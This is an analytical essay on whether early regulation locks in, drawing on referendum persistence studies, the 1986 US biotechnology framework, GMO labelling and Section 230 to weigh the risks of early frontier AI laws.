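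The Acts also complicate Callander's story. Carriage makers and railway companies saw road vehicles as a threat, and lobbyists pushed for the strict limits. A new industry may be weak when lawmakers first regulate it, but an early rule can still serve the stronger industries it threatens.

China's early rules for AI-generated content became outdated much faster. On 25 November 2022 it issued rules requiring "deep synthesis" services to label synthetic content and disclose it to users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days later. According to *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025), the rules had suited a niche technology and could not cope with mass adoption, and even their terminology became obsolete. New measures for "generative AI" took effect on 15 August 2023. This is good evidence that early rules become outdated, but China's ability to bring new ones into force within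 nine months makes it poor evidence that they lock in. China's internet regulator could write the new rules without waiting for a legislature, which an American agency can do only if Congress has already given it the power.

Detailed rules are especially vulnerable because regulators need more knowledge as rules become more prescriptive and industries more complex, and that knowledge goes out of date (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). One alternative is to make companies pay for harm after it happens. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that such liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios.

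*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the opposite case, crediting early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology with lasting advantages for the countries that complied. The weapons examples only weakly support regulating AI early, because governments had seen what those weapons did before agreeing to limit them.

### Building powers first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that building a competent regulator takes years. Most of their proposals would give the government more information and expertise. Companies would report to a federal agency and publish their safety plans, outside auditors would check them, and the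 law would protect employees who warned the government of serious dangers. The government would also test models, help companies guard against theft and pay enough to hire experts. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

They want agencies, not legislatures, to decide which models count as frontier models. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the definition quickly, but California would have had to pass a new law.

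Winter and Bullock also think that regulation is harder to reverse than most people expect. They see this as a reason not to impose detailed duties early, and equally as a reason not to block state laws before Congress has settled on a federal policy, because Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 and would probably not return to the subject soon.

Under this plan, reports and expertise improve the chance of knowing the right rule but do little for the chance of passing it. In the illustrative figures for year 5, raising the first chance from 80 to 95 per cent while leaving the second at 25 would increase the combined chance only from 20 to 24 per cent. To do better, the agency must already have the power to make binding rules, and a law granting that power is much harder to pass than one about reporting.

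LawAI (2026), the institute where Winter and Bullock work, proposes a more direct way to deal with this problem. Opponents of regulation may promise to regulate later, but the other side has little reason to believe them. Congress could instead pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In one sample text, on exports of risky models, the Secretary of Commerce must first find that an automated system can determine whether the law covers a model, with error rates of at most 1 per cent and for no more than $10,000 per model. LawAI concedes that a secretary hostile to regulation could delay this finding. Congress could also repeal the rule before it took effect, when no company had yet invested in complying.

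Giving an agency powers before anyone knows how it will use them is risky. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators may use new powers too eagerly, and argue that elected politicians should supervise them. They worry more about governments deliberately abusing such powers, so they left wider emergency powers off their list. Their example is the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency.

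Supervision by elected politicians is a weaker safeguard against capture, because Callander expects the industry to win over those same politicians. A lobby would gain little from capturing an agency that only collects reports. It would gain much more from capturing one that can define a frontier model, since one change to the definition could free a company from every other duty, and an agency can change it with far less publicity than Congress can.

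## Statistical studies of how long laws and defeats last

Winter and Bullock think regulation is harder to reverse than most people expect. Researchers can check this against the record of old laws, but they have to compare policies that passed with similar policies that failed. Counting the laws still in force isn't enough, because some of them would have passed a few years later even if they had failed the first time.

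### Referendums decided by a few votes

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, traced what happened to more than 800 state policies on which Americans had held close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

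The paper uses close votes because their results are close to random. If one state approves a measure with 50.4 per cent of the vote and another rejects a similar measure with 49.6 per cent, the two electorates wanted it almost equally, and bad weather on polling day could have swapped the results. A state that approves a measure by 70 to 30 probably differs in wealth, party and much else from one that rejects it by the same margin, so comparing those two would mix up the effect of the vote with the effects of those differences. Freitas-Groff therefore kept only measures that finished within 2.5 points of the threshold, which is usually 50 per cent. In this method, called regression discontinuity, researchers estimate the later outcome on each side of the threshold as the vote share approaches it, and treat the jump at the threshold as the effect of passing. Economists had already applied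 the idea to elections. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* treats the winner of a close race for the House of Representatives as though chance had picked the party.

This assumes that nobody can steer a result to a narrow win. That is fairly safe with hundreds of thousands of voters, but much less safe in a legislature, where leaders count likely votes before calling a vote and can hold back a bill that would narrowly lose. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but the samples were much smaller, and referendums in American states remain the best evidence.

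A century after a referendum, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly approved policies were in force, against just under 40 per cent of the narrowly rejected ones. Many of the rejected policies became law within the first few years or decades, and few did after that. If we assume that losing a referendum never helps a policy, about 40 in every 100 policies would have been in force a century later whichever way the vote went, about 20 would not have been in force either way, and the vote decided the outcome for the other 40. Treating the 80 per cent survival rate as the effect of the vote would therefore overstate that effect by a factor of two.

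The 100-year figures can come only from referendums held before the mid-1920s, and American politics has changed a lot since then. The 20-year figures draw on far more votes and show a gap of about the same size.

One reason the gap isn't larger is that the losers try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (2023), Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz used the same method to study local referendums on preserving open land. Municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure later held about 0.5 more referendums than those that narrowly approved one, and passed about 0.28 more. Counting the original vote, a narrow defeat therefore still left campaigners with about 0.72 fewer successful referendums on average. Campaigners did not systematically change their proposals after losing, although voters seem to have responded well when they did.

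Freitas-Groff also estimated that if the losers gave up for good, passing would make a difference of about 60 points instead of 40. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that winning on a first attempt has the same effect as winning on a later one. Still, a larger difference makes sense, since a defeat matters more when no one proposes the policy again.

### Why the gap lasts

Lasting agreement among voters can't explain the gap, because voters were about as divided where a measure narrowly failed as where it narrowly passed. The gap could come from feedback, if policies gain defenders once they are in force, or from inattention. Freitas-Groff favours inattention, having found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built up support over time. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short profile from Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, describes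 the theory as a model of political interest that rises and falls. In this model, campaigners get a question onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and a policy that half the state opposes stays in force because nobody is organising against it.

The differences between policies fit this explanation fairly well. The vote made less lasting difference where a policy directly affected more people or had drawn more press coverage before the election season. The policy's importance, which Freitas-Groff judged on a five-point scale and also measured by official cost forecasts, did not change how much lasting difference the vote made.

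Inattention and feedback predict different outcomes when a subject returns to the news. A policy that has acquired defenders may well survive, because they will fight for it. If people had merely forgotten about the policy, its fate depends on what the public wants by then. AI has rarely been out of the news since 2022 and interest in it keeps growing, so referendum results that depend on people losing interest may be a poor guide to AI policy.

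The referendums give strong evidence on whether the later outcome would have differed without the early decision, which is one test of lock-in. They give much weaker evidence on whether reversal gets harder with time. According to Freitas-Groff, repeal becomes rarer mainly because fewer people attempt it, so we don't learn how a determined attempt would have fared.

### Programmes that die and laws that change

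Federal spending programmes are much less durable. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. Programmes changed more often when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, and eliminations spiked in Reagan's first year. Howell said that scholars had been wrong to think of enacted bills as basically immortal.

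These findings are compatible with Freitas-Groff's. Congress usually has to vote on a programme's funding every year, whereas a rule written into state law stays there until somebody removes it. So if inattention preserves rules, it may well cause programmes to lose their funding.

For AI, this suggests that institutional capacity is more fragile than legal duties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on federal funding and looks like one of the 2,059 programmes, while SB 53's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks looks more like one of the referendum policies. But a study of programme deaths has no comparison group of programmes that Congress nearly created, so we can't use it to estimate how much difference the original decision made. A programme can also be counted as dead when Congress merges it into another, even though its work continues.

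Congress amends many laws without repealing them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why some significant federal laws keep their original terms while others soon change. They found that laws were more likely to be amended if they were written under divided government or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions were more durable. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the chance of amendment.

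Maltzman and Shipan found that laws passed under divided government are more likely to be amended, contrary to the common advice that a bipartisan law will last because both parties have a stake in it. This is possibly because a compromise contains things each side dislikes and hopes to change later. If the finding holds for AI, a federal frontier AI law passed by a Democratic Congress and signed by Trump in 2027 would be a good candidate for early amendment. California's SB 53, which one party could write largely as it liked, should be less likely to be amended. However, the study measures only whether Congress amended a law, and an amendment can strengthen a law as easily as weaken it. The difference may also arise because parties that share power legislate on different subjects.

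The Affordable Care Act doesn't fit these studies neatly. Democrats passed it in 2010 while they held the presidency and both chambers, with no Republican votes on final passage. Yet in a law review article, Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress or the courts have since repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and some with little fuss. He attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that helped the law pass also made parts of it easier to undo.

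Scheffler's example also shows a weakness in any study that records whether a law survives. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if some version of it is, so a law could lose most of its effect and still count as surviving. This could happen to an AI law if a legislature kept the duty to publish a safety framework but stopped paying anyone to read the published frameworks.

Executive orders raise a different problem, because presidents choose when to use them. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, argues that ease of revocation may only partly explain why orders are less durable than laws. Presidents may act alone because the groups that want a policy are too weak to get a law through Congress, and those groups are then too weak to protect the order later. Biden's executive order on AI fits this description. If this explanation is right, a law with the same contents would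 have had stronger groups to defend it, since Congress would be unlikely to have passed it without them. Foster adds that an order can sometimes survive a hostile successor if it has strengthened the groups that support it.

### How much policies change citizens

The studies so far measure what happened to policies. Another large body of research measures how policies affect people, where feedback should show up if it works through voters. The best-known example is Andrea Campbell's work on Social Security. In the 1950s, when pensions were small, older Americans were less active in politics than the middle-aged. As benefits grew, they became one of the most active groups. Richer people are more likely to contact officials on most subjects, but Campbell found that on Social Security, poorer pensioners, who depend on the cheque, were more active than richer ones.

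That reversal is the most persuasive part of the evidence. Older Americans also became healthier and better educated over the same decades, which could explain why they voted more, but not why the poorer ones became more active than the richer ones on this one subject. But a rise in participation shows only that Social Security changed its recipients, and the programme might have lasted without that change.

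In a review of the research, Campbell (2012) argued that a programme's political effects can differ from those of a pension, depending on how large and visible the benefits are, whether people can trace them to the government, who administers them, and other features of its design. Some designs discourage people from taking part in politics.

*Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen 2019) collects 65 published studies containing 578 estimates of how a policy affected citizens' attitudes or political activity. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. For 94 of them, Larsen could calculate a standardised effect, the number of standard deviations by which the outcome moves when the policy measure moves by one standard deviation. The average was 0.13 and the largest was 0.73. In a regression with one explanatory variable, an effect of 0.13 means that the policy accounts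 for about 1.7 per cent of the variation between people (0.13 squared).

Effects were larger on political participation than on general political attitudes, at about 0.17 against 0.07 in Larsen's simplest comparison. They were no larger for people who had personal experience of a policy than for people who merely lived under it, which is surprising if feedback comes mainly from receiving benefits. Larsen looked only at published work, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average could well be lower.

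Most of these studies also rely on a survey taken at one point in time, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy changed opinion or opinion produced the policy. People also choose whether to use a policy, and Larsen cites research on the Affordable Care Act showing that party affiliation affected whether people came into contact with it. A single survey can't separate two effects on opinion that may happen at different speeds. People often want less of something once the government has supplied more, which is why some political scientists compare the public to a thermostat, but the same policy might still build up support over decades.

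Most of the 65 studies are about welfare, schools or health care, and few deal with regulation. The studies closest to AI rules cover smoking bans, anti-discrimination laws, same-sex marriage and Norway's prostitution law, all of which affect things that ordinary people see or do. Frontier AI laws are much less visible, so their effect on public opinion is probably smaller than Larsen's average and may be too small for a survey to detect. The laws could still shape later politics through officials and organised groups, which Larsen's review leaves out.

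### From referendums to AI rules

Going only by Freitas-Groff's figures, one might expect about eight in ten early AI laws to survive in some form and about four in ten defeated proposals to become law eventually. Several things about AI should change those estimates.

American voters have used ballot measures to decide on marijuana, the minimum wage, taxes, redistricting and the treatment of farm animals. Most of these subjects change slowly, but frontier models in twenty years will not resemble today's. Freitas-Groff found that leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the gap between approved and rejected policies larger, because governments often repeal obsolete policies. AI rules will therefore probably be repealed more often than the average referendum policy. They may also become irrelevant without being repealed.

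The AI decisions weren't close votes either. One governor vetoed SB 1047, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs with an Application to School Expenditure* (2025) found that narrowly approved school spending raised local house prices, but cautions that places where the vote was decisive may differ in ways that change the size of the effect, or even its direction. Freitas-Groff tried to allow for this with a simulation, in which the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually anyway. That would cut the gap from about 40 points to about 30.

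Growing public interest should reduce the gap further, though nobody has measured by how much. Legislative bargaining should also reduce it, because a bill's sponsors can weaken it until it passes, while voters can only accept or reject a ballot measure. Freitas-Groff found that bills that failed in Congress often later became law in a weaker form, and that tax measures behaved similarly. For such policies, an early defeat may have little lasting effect on whether some law passes, but much more on how strict that law is.

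The day after a vote, the gap between approved and rejected policies in the share that are law is 100 points by definition. It shrinks as losers try again and winners face repeal, to roughly 40 points after 20 years. Over three or four years, an early decision on AI should therefore matter more than the long-run figures suggest, if only because its opponents have had little time to undo it. California's legislature took just one year to follow the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53, but the new law dropped the shutdown requirement. Whether the veto had a lasting effect depends on whether SB 53 counts as a version of SB 1047, and researchers could reasonably code it either way.

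## The 1986 biotechnology framework

Counting which policies survive reveals little about who kept them in place, so this section follows one early decision over several decades. In June 1986 the Reagan administration adopted the Coordinated Framework, a plan to regulate genetically engineered products through existing laws and agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would review food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would review plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would review pesticides and many engineered microbes. Forty years later, the three agencies still divide the work under this plan.

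### The options in 1983

In the early 1980s the main federal rules on genetic engineering were guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They applied to government-funded experiments, and scientists had written them for laboratory work. In June 1983 the NIH approved an outdoor test of "ice-minus", a bacterium that Berkeley researchers had altered to reduce frost damage to crops. Environmental groups complained that nobody was properly regulating such releases, and the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued.

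*Controlling Controversial Science* (McManigal 2013), an Oxford thesis based on archives and more than 40 interviews, traces how officials and companies came to support different plans. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, helped to lead a hearing that month, partly to find out whether Congress should write a new law. An EPA official testified that existing laws already gave the agency enough power. One of them, a 1976 law on toxic substances, would apply if the EPA classed engineered organisms as "chemical substances". Gore's report of February 1984 backed the EPA as the lead regulator. Large companies such as Monsanto also backed the EPA, whose demands they could afford to meet more easily than small competitors could. Many of USDA's research agencies preferred to leave the NIH in charge.

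The White House wanted to keep the EPA from taking over biotechnology regulation. John Cohrssen, a White House lawyer, recalled the fear that EPA regulation "could kill the technology". In the spring of 1984 the White House moved the question to a cabinet working group, which met in private. Its leader first planned a large White House committee to review every proposal, but the group dropped the idea as too complicated. Hoffmann (1989) notes in the *Drake Law Review* that officials settled on a science committee that could only coordinate and advise, after considering a board with powers of review.

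Some members of the group wanted no special regulation at all. When its chairman, David Kingsbury, presented the final plan to the cabinet, the commerce secretary asked whether it broke Reagan's commitment to deregulate. Kingsbury answered that the public needed to know somebody was watching the industry. He also believed that Congress would have acted if the president had not. In McManigal's account, the EPA's claim that it could act under existing law unintentionally helped persuade Democrats that they didn't need a new one, and the White House then divided the work among the agencies as it liked.

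The decision against a new law also limited what the agencies could regulate. Officials argued over whether to cover everything made with recombinant DNA, the technique for joining genes from different organisms, or to judge each product by its traits and use. Terry Medley, a USDA lawyer, pointed out that the department's plant pest law covered only organisms that might harm plants. Unless engineering itself made a plant more likely to be a pest, USDA would need a new law to cover every engineered plant. FDA officials had a similar worry about food law, and the group chose to regulate products by their traits and use.

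In practice, USDA reviewed an engineered plant if any inserted gene, or the carrier used to insert it, came from a plant pest. Engineers commonly used a plant-infecting bacterium as the carrier, so the rule covered most engineered crops. Jane Rissler, who left the EPA for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the debate about process and product "a farce".

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) justifies relying on existing laws on the grounds that they could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than a new law could. Officials also doubted that any single statute could cover products as different as drugs and microbes, and they expected agencies or Congress to make changes later. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*,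 companies had complained of "regulatory quicksand" and welcomed the framework, while a critic called the new rules rubber stamps.

### Rules before products

The FDA had no engineered food to review until 1989, when the Californian company CalGene approached it with a tomato that ripened slowly. Food law requires the agency to approve an added substance before sale unless experts generally recognise it as safe. The FDA could have treated the whole tomato as the added substance, which might have caught unexpected changes elsewhere in the plant. Instead, in its 1992 policy, the agency looked only at the inserted genetic material and presumed that new proteins were safe if they resembled proteins already in food.

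Companies could consult the FDA voluntarily, and most did, because the agency could remove unsafe products from sale. The FDA also concluded that it had no power to require labels on food simply because it was engineered. It did not follow the 1986 principle strictly. In practice, the consultations applied only to engineered food, and one FDA scientist, Linda Kahl, compared a strict product-based approach to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

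Calgene's tomato went on sale in 1994, eight years after the framework. Crops that resisted insects or tolerated weedkillers followed. The American acreage of engineered crops grew from 3.6 million to 143 million acres in about a decade, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a report for Congress (Cowan, 2010). Farmers who had switched to these crops had a direct reason to defend the rules.

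Callander describes a race between regulators and a rising industry, in which acting early lets government control the industry. The Reagan administration acted early, while the biotechnology companies were still split between two rival trade groups, which merged only in 1993. But the officials who acted first wanted the industry to grow, so its critics lost by the early decision. Thousands of letters reached the FDA in the 1990s, many of them hostile, but officials had already settled the general approach. Rissler recalled that critics thought it "probably not possible to make big changes at that level". She guessed that only a serious health scare, such as a death, could have reopened the question.

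The rules also affected which companies survived to lobby. Universities ran many of the earliest field trials, but CAST, a council of agricultural scientists, counted only three engineered crops from public institutions that had won American approval. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) reports that large companies submitted about 77 per cent of petitions to USDA for crops with inserted foreign genes from 2015 to 2020 and in 2025. It puts the average cost of a new trait at $115 million, including about $44 million (38 per cent) for regulatory work. The institute campaigns for looser rules, and some of the regulatory spending pays for approvals abroad. Even so, a company that has already paid these costs has little reason to want smaller rivals excused from them.

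### Sheingate and the committees

Sheingate (2006), in *Promotion Versus Precaution*, looks for a different explanation in congressional hearings, asking why the United States promoted engineered crops but was cautious about stem cells and cloning. Hearings on these applications differed in the kinds of committees that held them, the attention paid to risks and benefits, and the interest groups that took part. Sheingate argues that many of the differences between America and Europe reflect the way institutions reinforce past choices.

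Path dependence here works through the agenda. Once Congress treats an engineered crop as a farm product, bills about it go to members who care about farming, those members invite witnesses from farming, and the next bill seems to belong with them too. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee, observed at a hearing that farmers had planted engineered varieties on 94 per cent of his state's upland cotton acres (Senate Agriculture Committee, 2005). In the House, an agriculture subcommittee with biotechnology in its title held a hearing on the subject in 2014. Roll Call's *House Panel Hones Skills on Genetically Modified Consumers* (2014) compared the hearing to minor league baseball.

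But the committees may reflect the politics more than they shaped it. A senator from Georgia would probably have defended engineered cotton on any committee. Hearings also cover only what Congress chose to discuss, so they can't show how a strict bill would have fared in another committee. Sheingate's comparison with stem cell research helps a little because both cases come from the same country, but stem cell research also involved human embryos and therefore abortion politics.

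### Vermont's labels

Critics had their best chance with labelling of genetically modified food, because polls from the mid-1990s onwards showed large majorities in favour of it. The FDA had declined to require labels and bills in Congress had failed, so campaigners turned to the states. Voters narrowly rejected mandatory labels in California in 2012, in Washington in 2013, and in Oregon in 2014, where the margin was fewer than 1,000 votes out of about 1.5 million.

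In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food, which took effect on 1 July 2016. Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but several national food companies began labelling across the country because they did not want to print separate packets for one state. The industry asked Congress to preempt Vermont's law. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have blocked state labelling laws and left disclosure voluntary, but a similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016. That July, Congress passed a compromise that blocked state laws but made disclosure compulsory nationwide. President Barack Obama signed it four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

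The federal law barred states from requiring more than it did, and it was weaker than Vermont's because a company could comply by printing a code for shoppers to scan. Still, the campaigners had won a national labeling requirement from Congress, which the FDA had declined to impose in 1992. Supporters of preemption had offered no federal standard in exchange in 2015, but they accepted one in 2016. Proposals to preempt state AI laws later shifted in a similar way.

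The labelling fight did not change safety review. Breakthrough notes that Congress has told USDA to treat engineered crops differently from others only on disclosure. After thirty years of opposition, shoppers could find out more about their food, but the process for getting a crop to market had hardly changed.

### Why Europe went the other way

In 1990 the European Community wrote dedicated laws for genetically modified organisms, so genetic engineering itself triggered review. National governments could approve field trials, but growing or selling a crop commercially required approval at European level, through a complex procedure involving committees of member states. McManigal finds sporadic approvals between 1993 and 1998 and none from 1998 until 2004, when officials lifted an unofficial moratorium. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the moratorium had been unlawful.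 Farmers in the European Union still grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize, in Spain and Portugal.

Food scares are the most common explanation for the halt, and the timing fits. Engineered food arrived in European shops in 1996, at the height of the mad cow crisis. British ministers had told the public that beef was safe, and people then died from eating it, which damaged trust in any official who vouched for a new food. The 1990 law can't explain the halt by itself, since it had allowed some approvals before the scare, but it helps explain why the scare had such an effect. Approval in Europe depended on governments that had to answer to worried voters, while in America it depended on civil servants answering technical questions under a policy they had already written.

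*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the divergence to a broader change in the European politics of risk. If that is right, Europe might have become stricter regardless of what it decided in 1990. Britain's history also suggests this. In the 1970s and 1980s, Britain regulated laboratory work under a general workplace safety law with an expert advisory group, and its public knew as little about the technology as Americans did. Britain still experienced the backlash despite starting with an approach close to the American one, though by then European laws had replaced its own.

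Consumer opinion is a weaker explanation for American policy than it first appears. In one survey of the late 1990s, most Americans did not know that engineered food was already on sale, so they can hardly have endorsed it, and those who did know strongly favoured labels. National culture is also a weak explanation, because the two sides' positions were reversed on embryonic stem cell research. Britain permitted it under a 1990 law, and President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for it in 2001.

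Farm interests better explain why the American policy lasted than why it began, since farmers had no engineered crops to defend in 1986. The industry's organisation may also have mattered. Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, suggests that producers may have been too slow to form their own group in Europe. It also finds that people in places with mandatory labels are more critical of the technology, though governments may have required labels where people were already suspicious.

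### Changes since 2018

The details of the American rules had already changed. USDA amended them six times between 1988 and 2005, and in 1993 it replaced the full permit with a simple notification for some crops. It went much further in May 2020 with the SECURE rule, which regulated engineered organisms based more on their properties and less on the method used to make them. Environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal court in California vacated the rule because USDA had broken the law on how agencies make rules. The order restored the earlier regulations, so critics of engineered crops had in effect brought back the 1987 system.

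That system may not last. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), published in May, USDA asked whether it should keep distinguishing engineered from conventional organisms. One option is to rely on its general rules for plant pests. The Weed Science Society of America objected in its response, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), urging the department to keep the special rules until the staff who run the general ones have a framework as good as that of USDA's biotechnology office. Specialised agencies gain allies like this over time. USDA was still using the restored petition process in November 2026, when it asked for comments on a request to deregulate an engineered corn (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

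Other reformers have disagreed about whether agencies can fix the rules without Congress. ITIF's *How the Biden Administration Can Accelerate Prosperity by Fixing Agricultural-Biotech Regulations* (2021), from a pro-innovation think tank, asked for a few regulatory actions. By 2026 Breakthrough, which also supports the technology, wanted both agency action and the kind of statute that the Reagan White House had avoided, so that looser rules would outlast the administration that made them.

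Europe has changed its law more clearly. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited crops were genetically modified organisms and fell under the strict rules. Gene editing can slightly change a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the Parliament and Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force in July and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

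*EU passes gene editing regulation* (Davies, 2026) reports that the EU will exempt plants from its old rules if they have no more than 20 genetic modifications, of kinds that conventional breeding could produce. Farmers' organisations, commodity groups and the biotechnology industry backed the change, and opponents objected to its provisions on transparency and patents. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants stay under the strict regime, organic farmers may not use any gene-edited plants, and governments may still ban cultivation of the more heavily altered ones. *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation* (Kenneally and O'Farrell, 2026) describes the U.S. and European systems as growing more alike, but the European change is limited and excludes crops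 with foreign genes, which caused the original dispute.

### What the case proves about lock-in, and about AI

The American framework's division of work among the agencies has easily survived six changes of party in the presidency since 1986. This is limited evidence of its durability, because every administration broadly supported engineered crops and none came to office wanting to dismantle the system.

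It is less clear whether reversal became harder with time. Each year critics faced a larger industry and more farmers using its products, and their attempts to get stricter federal rules failed. But their attempts had failed in the early years too. The one comprehensive rewrite, in 2020, came from officials who wanted lighter rules, and it lost in court on procedural grounds.

The case is weakest on what would have happened under a different decision. McManigal thinks a new law would have caused delay and very likely produced stricter rules. This is plausible, but it rests on one researcher's judgement and participants' memories. The EPA was hardly determined to stop the technology, and in 1985 it approved a private company's version of the ice-minus test. Engineered crops might well have reached American fields under an EPA-led system. The early decision probably had less effect on whether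 the crops were grown than on which agencies gained expertise and on the lack of labels for two decades.

The effect of relying on old statutes is the part of this history most likely to apply to AI. In 1986 that choice determined which products the agencies could regulate, and it left the details to officials whom the president could direct. The Vermont episode also applies, and more strongly, because California is a far larger market than Vermont and companies have more to lose by ignoring its rules.

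The conditions that kept biotechnology politically quiet do not apply to frontier AI. Reagan's officials wrote their framework years before anyone could buy an engineered tomato, whereas AI was already in daily use and constantly in the news when lawmakers began working on rules for frontier models. The FDA could take a food off the shelves, but American agencies had no comparable power over a dangerous model. Americans also never blamed a disaster on engineered crops, so nobody knows whether the framework would have survived one.

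Both systems came under the most strain when the technique changed. Gene editing made Europe rewrite a definition from 1990, and it made USDA's reliance on plant-pest genes look arbitrary, since an edited plant may contain none. Training compute also describes how developers make a model, so legislators who define frontier AI by it may face the same problem sooner, because AI methods change much faster than crop breeding.

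## Internet law in the 1990s

The biotechnology framework lasted partly because few people outside the industry paid attention to it. American internet law began just as early, when most households had never been online. Its best-known provision, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Politicians of both parties have attacked Section 230 for the past decade, so it is a harder test of lock-in than the rules for engineered crops, which no president tried to abolish.

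### A shield inside a censorship law

In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused a brokerage called Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York state trial judge ruled that Prodigy was liable as a publisher because it had promoted itself as a service that controlled what appeared on its message boards. The judge recognized that other services might stop moderating to avoid liability, but expected the market to reward those that continued. *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) notes that Stratton Oakmont dropped the case that October in return for an apology. By then the industry had already taken the issue to Congress.

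Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote a provision that reversed the ruling, so that a service could remove some posts without becoming responsible for the rest. The House adopted it in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4. The Senate had passed a criminal ban on showing indecent material to minors online. Cox and Wyden had offered their provision as an alternative to that ban, but the negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills kept both. President Bill Clinton signed the result in February 1996.

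In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules as a violation of free speech. Section 230 survived because the plaintiffs had not challenged it. Congress had enacted a bargain that protected websites from lawsuits and required them to keep indecent material from children, and after sixteen months only the protection was left. Cox and Wyden had intended that protection, and the House had backed it as a separate amendment, but Congress as a whole had only passed it together with the indecency rules.

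### Self-regulation and a tax ban

Five days after the Supreme Court's ruling, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead", and its second was that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. It also called for a review of existing laws that might hinder such trade. The framework was a policy paper and bound nobody outside the executive branch, so it could have a lasting effect only by shaping the policy agenda.

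The US nearly abandoned its 1997 preference for self-regulation within three years. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a general law on online privacy. A change of government helped to preserve self-regulation. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, a new chairman dropped the request, and Congress still hasn't passed such a law.

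The third early choice was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. A Senate committee had counted 6,600 state and local governments that might tax online business. The act stopped them from taxing internet access and from imposing special taxes on online trade. Many shoppers wrongly thought it made online purchases tax-free, and Chander thinks this mistake probably helped companies such as Amazon and eBay.

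Congress wrote the ban on taxing internet access to last three years, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. States that already taxed access could keep doing so until 2020. The expiry dates seem to have helped the ban survive, because each time Congress had to choose between renewing it and letting a new charge appear on voters' monthly bills. This history is relevant to lawmakers considering a temporary limit on state AI laws, like the three-year one in the June 2026 draft. The comparison isn't exact, because the end of an AI preemption clause would not show up on voters' monthly bills.

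### How judges widened the shield

Section 230 forbids courts to treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posted. American law had long distinguished publishers from distributors, such as bookshops and libraries, which become liable only if they know about unlawful material and fail to act. The statute did not mention distributors. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Kenneth Zeran sued over hoax advertisements that carried his phone number, and argued that America Online was liable as a distributor because he had complained about them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred distributor liability too. It reasoned that companies would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint, whether or not it was defamatory.

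Other appeals courts followed. Judges applied the shield to dating sites, auction sites and search engines. In 2008 they applied it to MySpace, after a man assaulted a fourteen-year-old girl he had met through the site. Printed magazines had no such protection, and in 1992 a court held *Soldier of Fortune* liable for millions of dollars over an advertisement that led to a contract killing.

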